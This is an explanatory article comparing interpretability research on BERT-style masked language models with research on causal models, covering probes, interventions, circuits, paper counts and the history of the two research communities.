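# BERTology: interpretability research on BERT-style models, compared with research on causal language models

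## What are masked and causal language models, and what does it mean to interpret one?

BERTology is the study of what BERT and similar language models represent and how they work. BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for text that Google released in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported record results on eleven language tasks. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of the model, many of them attempts to find out what it had learned.

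BERT is a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. Today's chatbots and agents are causal language models, which learn to predict each word from only the words before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early causal language model. It is convenient to compare with BERT because its smallest version has almost the same size and shape.

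### Inside a transformer

Both models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and GPT-2's has 50,257. Common words like "keys" are single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version of each model), and adds another vector that marks the token's place in the text. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer, so a nine-token sentence in a twelve-layer model has 108 hidden states, plus the nine initial vectors.

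Each layer has two parts. The attention heads come first, and they move information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ as it enters the layer, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight the head puts on that position. The weights for each $i$ sum to one, and the network recomputes them for every text. The matrix $W_{OV}$ stays the same after training and determines what kind of information the head copies. For instance, a head that puts most of its weight on a sentence's subject could copy the fact that the subject is plural.

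The feed-forward layer comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to the resulting numbers (the neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smaller BERT), and multiplies by a second matrix. Heads and feed-forward layers both add their results to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a researcher can ask how much each one contributed. These contributions are easier to separate in GPT-2 than in BERT, because BERT also rescales the hidden state after every addition.

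At the end, an output head turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. (Researchers sometimes apply this head to earlier layers as well, a technique called the logit lens.)

The main architectural difference between the two families is the range of $j$ in the formula above. In BERT, $j$ covers the whole text, while in a causal model it stops at $i$, so no position receives information from positions to its right. Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base, the smaller of their two models, the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and they describe the two designs as nearly identical apart from this restriction on attention.

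BERT-base has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 110 million parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and the same width, but 124 million parameters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the figure as 117 million because of a counting error, but later papers, such as *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), use the correct one. GPT-2's larger vocabulary roughly explains the gap with BERT, since 20,257 extra tokens at 768 numbers each add about 15.6 million parameters.

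### Two training objectives

Take a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For BERT, a random procedure selects a set $S$ of positions and corrupts the text there, which gives a damaged version $\tilde{x}$. Training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

A causal model needs no corruption and no selection. Its training maximises a sum over every position:

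$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues used this split to reduce the mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning, because the labelled text used for fine-tuning contains no mask tokens. The split also matters for interpretability because it trains BERT's output head at some positions that hold ordinary words.

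In *XLNet*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) point out another drawback of masking. When a text has several masked words, BERT predicts each one without taking its other predictions into account. If both the noun and the verb are masked in "The ___ to the cabinet ___ on the table", the training objective doesn't stop BERT from favouring "key" in the first gap and "are" in the second. A causal model's predictions multiply together to give a proper probability for the whole text, but the model can't use the context to the right of the word it is predicting.

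Besides the mask token, which papers write as [MASK], BERT has two other special tokens that BERTology papers often discuss. CLS (for "classification") opens every input. It stands for no word, so its final hidden state can serve as a summary of the whole input, though Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful sentence summary before fine-tuning. SEP marks where one passage ends and another begins. BERT needs it partly because of a second training task, in which the network uses the CLS position to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. GPT-2 uses none of these three tokens.

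The training data also differs. BERT was trained on books and English Wikipedia, while GPT-2 was trained on about eight million web documents, with Wikipedia removed. The training objective is therefore only one possible cause of internal differences between the two models.

### The keys to the cabinet

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tests whether a network predicts a singular or a plural verb when a sentence is cut off before the verb. In one of the paper's examples, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys". But "cabinet" is nearer and singular, so a model that matches the verb to the latest noun will predict "is". Linzen and colleagues call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor.

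The test works on a causal model without changes. The researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next token. BERT needs an adapted version. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) gives BERT the whole sentence with the mask token in place of the verb, then compares the scores of the two verbs at that position. Unlike the causal model, BERT therefore also receives the words after the verb, in this case "on the table".

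The words after the blank don't reveal the verb's number in this sentence, but in others they do. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ heirlooms", the last word shows that the verb should be plural. Because of cases like this, Goldberg dropped the "is" and "are" examples from the naturally occurring sentences. On the rest, BERT-base preferred the right verb 97% of the time, even with four attractors between the subject and the verb. The older recurrent network that Linzen and colleagues had trained specifically for agreement was right in 82.4% of its four-attractor cases. The figures are not strictly comparable, since BERT had more training text and could also see the words after the verb.

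The two models also make the prediction at different positions. BERT predicts from its hidden state at the blank. The blank is not yet part of a causal model's input, so that model predicts from its hidden state at the attractor, "cabinet". That state has to encode the grammatical number of a different noun. A layer-by-layer comparison should therefore match BERT's hidden states at the blank with the causal model's hidden states at "cabinet".

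Now change "keys" to "key" and run each model again.

| Position | BERT, with the verb masked | Causal model, given the words before the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The | can change from layer 1 on | never changes |
| keys → key | changes from the start | changes from the start |
| to, the, cabinet | can change from layer 1 on | can change from layer 1 on |
| the blank | can change from layer 1 on | has no hidden state yet |
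| on, the, table | can change from layer 1 on | not in the input |

In BERT, changing one letter of the input can change every hidden state after the first layer, including those at CLS and SEP. In the causal model, the state at "The" is the same at every layer with or without the change. A researcher tracing how "keys" affects the verb in a causal model can therefore rule out part of the sentence before starting. In BERT, the information might reach the verb indirectly, through "table".

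### What people use the two models for

Developers usually use BERT to label or retrieve text. They replace its output head with a small new layer and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative. Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues say that anyone who starts from the pretrained model can reproduce all their results in at most an hour on a single Google cloud AI processor. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019.

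Context from both sides of a word helps with this kind of task. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT-base on the same data and fine-tuned it in the same way. It scored 77.8 on a benchmark for finding the answer to a question in a passage, while the matching bidirectional model scored 87.9. The gap was much smaller on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the scores were 82.1 and 83.9.

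A causal model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Many tasks need no fine-tuning because a user can phrase them as text to continue. Radford and colleagues gave the largest GPT-2 a document and a series of questions about it, and its continuations matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. A causal model therefore uses its original output head for every token it writes, whereas most applications of BERT discard that head and keep the hidden states.

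### Three questions for an interpreter

Interpreting a model means explaining its behaviour by what happens inside it. This can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

**What information is present?** To test whether the hidden state at the blank contains the fact that the verb should be plural, a researcher can train a probe. A probe is a small classifier or linear map that reads a property, such as singular or plural, from a model's hidden states. If the probe does well on new sentences, the hidden states contain that property in a form the probe can extract.

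Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this for BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. At a noun's position, the probe predicted number almost perfectly at every layer. At a masked verb, it did no better than chance before the first layer, as expected, since the mask token is the same whichever verb it hides. Information about number then built up, and nearly all of it was present by the middle layers.

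A property can be present in a model's hidden states without affecting its output. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers perform an intervention, which means they deliberately change the model's internal state and check whether its output changes. If erasing grammatical number (singular or plural) from the hidden state of "keys" makes BERT choose the wrong verb more often, BERT was using that information.

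Lasri and colleagues found this. Erasing number at the noun hurt performance only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb hurt performance only after layer 9, so the information seems to have moved from the noun to the verb by then. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, likewise found that manipulating BERT's encoding of number has predictable effects on its choice of verb.

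Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could predict each position's nesting depth (correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth), yet removing that information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that the attention head does use depth in selecting where to attend, so a finding that a model does not use some information applies only to the specific intervention tested.

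**How does the model compute the output?** Answering this means identifying the steps of the computation and the parts of the model that carry them out. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) do this for Pythia-1B, an open causal model with 16 layers, using sentence openings like "The keys to the cabinet". Neurons at the subject's position store whether the subject is singular or plural. An attention head carries this information to the last position, where other neurons turn it into a preference for "are" over "is".

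Their main test, activation patching, copies the activity of chosen parts of the model from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the cabinet". They measure how much this shifts the model's preference between "are" and "is", as a share of the shift caused by changing the noun itself. Eighteen neurons and one attention head account for most of the behaviour. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had found a similar arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B, another causal model, where a single head passes the subject's grammatical number to later neurons.

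Lasri and colleagues give a less tidy account of BERT. Cutting attention from the masked verb to its subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while cutting attention from every position to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information evidently reaches the verb through other words.

Behaviour alone would not have revealed any of this. Yao and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-1B saved during training. The model already got 99% of their test pairs right at step 2,000 of 143,000, and it stayed above 90% to the end, but the mechanism kept changing. Two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number early on, and a third had taken over by the end.

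## How lopsided was the research, and why did BERT get most of it?

Researchers were looking for grammar inside neural networks before BERT existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the first focused studies to 2016, the year of Linzen and colleagues' agreement test with the keys and the cabinet. Most of the networks studied then were recurrent, meaning that they read a text one word at a time and updated a running summary after each word.

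The field got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in October 2018, the month Google released BERT. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) report in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that it drew 75 submissions and that more than 600 people signed up. Many of the submissions concerned recurrent networks. Giulianelli and colleagues, who won the best paper award, trained classifiers to read grammatical number from the hidden states of a recurrent language model. When a classifier got the number wrong, they shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that would correct it, and the language model's own predictions improved. Researchers were therefore already using probes and interventions on language models in 2018, although probes also had other names, such as "diagnostic classifiers".

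Alishahi and colleagues mention only two submissions about transformers. Both examined a translation system's encoder, which reads the source sentence and, like BERT, uses context from both sides of each word. In one, Raganato and Tiedemann tried to recover grammatical relations from the attention weights and trained classifiers on every layer. They found syntactic information throughout the encoder, and semantic information was easier to extract from the higher layers. Other researchers soon applied the same methods to BERT.

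Goldberg's agreement test on BERT appeared in January 2019, three months after the model. The first version of the survey *A Primer in BERTology*, from February 2020, drew on more than 40 analysis studies. Anna Rogers, one of its authors, recalls in The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* that there were over a hundred papers by June, and that the survey reached the journal's page limit in August. The published version covers more than 150 papers, but some of them are about how to train or compress BERT, so the two versions' counts aren't quite comparable. Despite all this research, Rogers thought it was still unclear why BERT worked so well.

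The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track to its annual conference in 2020. The organisers explain in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) that understanding the best models had become critical while the field was pushing for higher performance. According to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020), the track received 95 of the conference's 3,429 submissions and accepted 29. Its share of submissions was under 3%, but the older track on syntax and parsing received only 60. The whole field was also growing fast, with total submissions to ACL up from 1,544 two years earlier.

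Interpretability research kept growing after that. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted 90 interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP (another leading conference on language processing) in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track it compared. But the count doesn't separate papers on BERT from papers on GPT-2.

### Counting papers by model

López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, do separate them. They reviewed 160 papers that look inside language models for linguistic knowledge, and recorded which models each paper examined. These are the counts for the most studied models and for the GPT family:

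| Model | Type | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and its single-language variants | masked | 122 |
| RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and its variants | masked | 39 |
| Multilingual BERT | masked | 38 |
| GPT-2 and its single-language variants | causal | 13 |
| XLNet | predicts words in varying orders | 13 |
| ELMo | recurrent | 12 |
| XLM-R | masked, multilingual | 11 |
| GPT | causal | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | causal | 2 |

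A paper that examined several models counts once for each, so the rows add up to more than 160. About three-quarters of the papers examined BERT or one of its single-language variants. The three GPT rows cover at most 19 papers, or 12%. López-Otal and colleagues found no papers on Llama or BLOOM, two newer causal models with downloadable weights.

The way they chose the papers could explain part of this imbalance. They began with a Google Scholar search for work published between 2018 and October 2024, which returned about 5,580 results. To match, a paper had to mention "transformer" or "BERT", plus a word such as "probe" or "interpret", plus a word such as "syntax" or "semantic". They dropped papers with fewer than three citations and kept roughly the hundred top-ranked ones for each year, with a separate selection for papers that Google Scholar listed under the preprint server arXiv. Two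 people then judged each of the remaining 876 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and a closer reading reduced the list to 160.

The search string names BERT and no other model. A paper on GPT-2 would still match, since it would almost certainly contain the word "transformer". But there were only a hundred or so places a year, and Google Scholar probably ranks papers with "BERT" in the title higher for this search. The handling of preprints may add to the bias toward BERT. López-Otal and colleagues kept an arXiv paper only if it also appeared in ACL's archive, so a paper from a general machine-learning conference could be excluded if Google Scholar listed its preprint.

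They also excluded models adapted after pretraining. This removes chatbots, which include most of the causal models that the public has heard of. Excluding fine-tuned models probably removes more work on BERT than on causal models, because developers normally fine-tune BERT before using it. Studies of only a model's output were excluded too, which would rule out Goldberg's test on BERT and most outside research on GPT-3.

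I doubt these choices could produce a ratio of nine to one.

To do so, the search would have had to miss more than a hundred papers on GPT-2 of the same kind as those it found. ELMo is a useful check because its name is not in the search string either. It is a recurrent network from 2018, not a transformer, but it still appears in 12 papers, only one fewer than GPT-2. Ferrando and colleagues also report that earlier surveys of interpretability in language processing focused mainly on models like BERT.

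The restriction to linguistic knowledge matters much more. Of the 160 papers, 113 deal with syntax, 82 with word or sentence meaning and 38 with morphology (the forms of words), with some papers covering more than one. A study of how GPT-2 continues a repeated sequence or adds two numbers would not qualify. Research on circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a behaviour, is largely of that kind. The nine-to-one ratio therefore describes research on linguistic knowledge in pretrained models and doesn't measure how much circuit research there was on either family.

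### Why BERT?

BERTologists mostly cited the model's results as their reason for studying it. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Olga Kovaleva and colleagues note that BERT-based models were dominating the leaderboards of two standard benchmarks, SQuAD for question answering and GLUE for a range of language tasks, but that the mechanisms behind this success were unclear. *A Primer in BERTology* calls BERT a "must-have baseline" and warns that people who don't know why a model works can improve it only by trial and error.

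GPT-2 had no comparable record in 2019. It had only roughly matched older question-answering systems, so anyone building a classifier or a search engine that year had much more reason to wonder about BERT than about GPT-2.

Benchmarks explain the rush of 2019 and 2020 well, but the papers that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed run to late 2024, long after BERT lost its place at the top. They argue that BERT and RoBERTa are ageing but still competitive, and small enough to study in detail. Habit probably played a role too, because researchers with a new probing method need earlier results to compare it with, and most of those were for BERT.

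The way developers use BERT also made probing an obvious thing to try. Developers replace the output head with a classifier, and a probe is much like that classifier, except that it predicts a linguistic label such as "plural noun" instead of a commercial one such as "positive review". Rogers writes that most BERT analysis papers used probes of some sort, and López-Otal and colleagues found classifier probes in about three-quarters of the 160 papers they reviewed (they give the number as 122 in one place and 117 in another). GPT-2 outputs the next word, so the natural question is how the model arrived at that word.

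Practical use only partly explains the focus on BERT. If it had been the main motive, one would expect more of the research to be about fine-tuned models, because developers usually fine-tune the whole of BERT. Most probing papers instead leave it as it was after pretraining. Rogers similarly complains that fill-in-the-blank tests reveal little about the fine-tuned models that people actually use.

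Many of the researchers had other motives anyway. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of the early work as an attempt to find out how neural networks capture linguistic concepts. Older language-processing systems used concepts such as parts of speech as explicit inputs. Neural networks worked without these inputs, so it was natural to ask whether they had learned the concepts on their own.

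An interest in grammar is not by itself a reason to choose BERT, though. Giulianelli and colleagues had studied agreement in a recurrent language model. If anything, a linguist who wanted to run Linzen and colleagues' agreement test in early 2019 would have found GPT-2 easier to start with, because the test has to be adapted for BERT but not for GPT-2.

BERT has an advantage when a linguistic property depends on later words. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb meaning "to crew", but only the words after it reveal this. GPT-2's hidden state at "man" is the same as in "The old man the boys admired", where "man" is a noun. BERT's hidden state can reflect the rest of the sentence, so a probe has a chance of getting the label right. BERT has the same advantage when a probe reconstructs a sentence's full grammatical tree from the hidden states of its words, which Hewitt and Manning tried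 on BERT in 2019 with partial success. López-Otal and colleagues credit that paper with setting off much of the later search for linguistic knowledge.

### Were causal models too big, or closed?

López-Otal and colleagues give another reason for the shortage of work on causal models. Methods that examine a model's internals need much more computing power as models grow, and outsiders can't use them on models whose weights are secret, as those of OpenAI's GPT models have been since GPT-3.

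This explanation does not work for the early years. GPT-2 small was public in 2019 and is only about an eighth larger than BERT-base, so a graduate student who could run one could run the other. Some people did study GPT-2. *A Primer in BERTology* mentions, in a footnote, a 2019 study of its attention by Vig and Belinkov. OpenAI's first GPT, which BERT-base matches in size, appears in only four of the 160 papers. BERT's lead also predates GPT-3, since Rogers and colleagues already had about a hundred papers on BERT to survey when GPT-3 arrived in the middle of 2020.

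BERT's size even encouraged this research at the time. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky observe that transformers were too large for most researchers to train repeatedly, changing one part each time to learn what it contributes. They give this as one reason so many people analysed the finished model instead.

Size and secrecy better explain what happened after 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as BERT-base, and OpenAI did not release them, so outside researchers couldn't look inside the most impressive language model of 2021. But GPT-2 was still available, and open causal models of many sizes followed, including Pythia-1B, in which Yao and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement. Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-2 small in one of the best-known circuit studies, published in 2023. GPT-3's size and secrecy therefore explain why few people outside OpenAI studied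 its internals, but not why they studied BERT's instead of GPT-2's. BERT's benchmark results and suitability for probing explain that more convincingly.

### A second community

Much of the work on causal models came from a different group of people, whose origins Saphra and Wiegreffe trace to research on image models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working at OpenAI, and first used it publicly in a series of online articles about circuits in networks that classify pictures, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021. He wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classification. Saliency methods were then the usual way of interpreting image models, but researchers were becoming sceptical of them.

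In 2021 the project turned to language. Several of the researchers had moved to Anthropic, where they published a new series of articles on transformers. One of these, by Elhage and colleagues, defines mechanistic interpretability by comparing it to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The group's next major finding was that pairs of attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard this as an advance on earlier studies, which had described predictable heads one at a time.

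Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and some had none in machine learning. They often joined because of the argument that language models could become an existential threat and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. This motive largely explains their choice of model. They were worried about GPT-3 and its successors, and a small causal model is more similar to GPT-3 than BERT is.

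They also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most of their results appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated on Slack and Discord and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The paper counts above miss nearly all of this work. López-Otal and colleagues looked only for peer-reviewed work, and Mosbach and colleagues warn that their figures leave out forum posts, company blogs and machine-learning conferences. The shift towards causal models after 2021 was therefore larger than either count shows.

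The two groups began to notice each other when the newer one started submitting papers to academic conferences, and researchers in the older one were sometimes displeased. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a 2023 paper on reading and controlling hidden states "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas wrote on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

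Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree with the complaint. They point out that popular guides for newcomers often start the history of language-model interpretability in 2021 or 2022, after most of the work on BERT. They also note that in a widely read guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, misattributed activation patching to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues. Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

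Their history comes from the older community (Saphra presented work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop) and reports the newer community's view only briefly. In the same guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the wider field because of its culture and research taste. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that the newer community had not engaged with the specialised language-processing venues. ACL's rules on preprints, since relaxed, had discouraged submissions. Many researchers in the older community were also unaware of what was happening on the forums.

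The complaint is more convincing about missing credit than about repeated results. Probing, neuron analysis and interventions all existed before 2021, and a newcomer who skipped the BERT literature would have missed both the methods and years of argument about their flaws. But reusing a method on a different kind of model doesn't by itself repeat a result, and there were so few papers on GPT-2 that there was often no earlier finding about causal models to rediscover.

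The dispute has also left the term "mechanistic interpretability" with several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model
- any research on a model's internals
- research by members of the newer community
- all interpretability research

Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on the verb, so their experiments fit the first definition. The third definition classifies work by who wrote it. Andreas suspected that the label was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". This would be a problem for anyone trying to measure research on causal models by counting papers that use the label.

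The boundary has blurred since then. Researchers from the ACL community now study circuits in causal models, and some who responded to a 2024 survey by Mosbach and colleagues named articles from the newer community among their influences. Many have also adopted the "mechanistic" label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives: students ask for the topic by name, and charities concerned about AI risk have given millions of dollars in grants for it.

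## What did probing find inside BERT?

Researchers who probed BERT soon disagreed about which layers contain which kinds of linguistic information, partly because they trained and scored their probes differently.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's hidden states reveal a word's part of speech. The word "change" is a noun in "a change of plan" and a verb in "plans change", so a list of words and their usual tags is not enough. The standard procedure goes like this:

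1. Freeze BERT, so that none of its parameters can change during the experiment.
2. Run sentences through it and save each word's hidden state after one chosen layer. When BERT has split a word into several tokens, use the last token's state or average them.
3. Attach a label to each word, such as "noun" or "verb", usually from text that linguists have annotated by hand.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone.
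5. Measure its accuracy on sentences that were not in the training set.
6. Repeat for the other layers and compare.

The simplest classifier is linear. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues chose linear probes to find out what information is easy to extract. They ran seventeen tasks on every layer of BERT-base and the 24-layer BERT-large.

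On layer 6 of BERT-base, their probe identified parts of speech with 97% accuracy. But the same kind of probe reached 90% on BERT's initial vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding words. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a high score means little without a baseline. The layers' real contribution here is to reduce the error rate from 10% to 3%. (A probe can also memorise labels word by word, which is why later researchers added control tasks with arbitrary labels.)

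In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied the same procedure to 25 models, from BERT-base to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In English, a linear probe could identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, with roughly 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy in recovering the word's dictionary form fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type.

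### Looking for whole parse trees

A part-of-speech probe considers one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether BERT's hidden states encode the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. Linguists often draw this structure as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to success change", both "the" and "to" depend on "keys", "success" depends on "to", and "keys" depends on the verb "change". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them:

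| | The | keys | to | success | change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **keys** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **to** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **success** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **change** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

"Success" is next to "change" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is only one link away. A model with access to these distances could therefore find the noun the verb must agree with.

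The structural probe looks for the same distances in the geometry of the hidden states. Its only trainable part is a matrix $B$, which maps every hidden state to a new vector. The probe's prediction for words $i$ and $j$ is the squared length of the difference between their new vectors:

$$d_B(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training looks for the $B$ that brings these predictions as close as possible to the true tree distances $d_T(i,j)$, over all pairs of words in all training sentences $s$:

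$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \right|$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating, since they have many more word pairs. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

For the example sentence, an ideal $B$ could send the five words to these points:

- keys: (0, 0, 0, 0)
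- The: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- to: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- success: (0, 1, 1, 0)
- change: (0, 0, 0, 1)

"Success" and "change" differ in three coordinates, by 1 in each, so their squared distance is 3, as in the table. The other nine pairs also match the table.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. The example suggests a possible reason. With ordinary distances, "keys" would have to be exactly halfway between "the" and "to", and also between "the" and "change". That would put "to" and "change" at the same point, although they should be two apart. Ordinary distances therefore can't reproduce this tree, however many dimensions there are.

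To score the probe on a new sentence, a program joins the words into a tree using the links with the smallest total predicted distance. It then counts how many links match the human annotation. If it joined "change" to "success" instead of "keys", it would have three of the four links right and score 75%. A second probe uses the squared length of $Bh_i$ to predict each word's depth in the tree. The word with the smallest predicted depth should be the root, which is "change" in this sentence.

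Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on hand-annotated newspaper text and compared them with several baselines:

| Input | Correct links | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| No probe, each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's initial word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Weighted averages of those vectors, with nearby words counting most | 51.7% | 54.3% |
| Those vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
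| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The untrained recurrent layer is the most informative baseline. It mixes in context, and its probe learned from the same annotated sentences, but that probe got about twice as many links wrong as the one on BERT-base. The BERT-base probe therefore can't have learned to parse without help from BERT's hidden states. The tree information was also compact, since results stopped improving once $B$ produced vectors with 64 or 128 dimensions, although BERT-base's hidden states have 768.

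The paper's abstract says that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the models, which slightly overstates the result, since at 80% accuracy a twenty-word sentence has about four wrong links. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article, shows recovered trees in which "the" is attached to a verb. In the same examples, the subject stays close to its verb even when several other nouns separate them. But BERT had received the whole sentence, including the verb, so this is an easier test than predicting the verb's form.

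Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, found signs of tree structure by a different method. They trained a second network to reconstruct BERT's representation of a sentence from its words and their positions, which they described in several ways. Plain word order worked best for the lowest four layers. From layer 5 up, a word's position in the syntax tree worked best, although at layer 12 its error was only 9% lower than that of left-to-right order.

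### Does BERT repeat the classical pipeline?

Older language-processing software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and then analyzed its meaning, such as who did what to whom. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) argues that the same steps appear in the same order from BERT's lower layers to its higher ones.

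Their method is edge probing, introduced in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). It turns every task into labeling one or two stretches of text, which makes tasks easier to compare. For example, given "Pierre Vinken" and "join" from the sentence "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the classifier has to label Vinken as the one joining. It receives only the hidden states inside the two stretches, so any information about the rest of the sentence must have come through BERT. On the original set of tasks, models like BERT represented syntax well, but on semantic tasks they were only slightly better than word vectors without context.

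Tenney and colleagues used two measures to locate each task in the network. For one of them, the classifier receives a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights along with everything else:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma$ is a learned scaling factor. Each task has its own weights. The weights' centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, is higher if the classifier relies more on upper layers.

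The other measure uses a series of classifiers. The first receives only the initial vectors, the next also receives layer 1, and so on up the network. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the "expected layer" of a task is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a three-layer model scores 80 with the initial vectors, 90 with layer 1 added, 94 with layer 2 and 95 with layer 3. The improvements are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 3) / 15 = 1.4. The best score comes with layer 3, but most of the improvement comes earlier.

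On average, parts of speech came lowest in BERT's layers, followed by parsing, named entities (names of people, places and organisations), semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The older software handled these tasks in roughly the same order.

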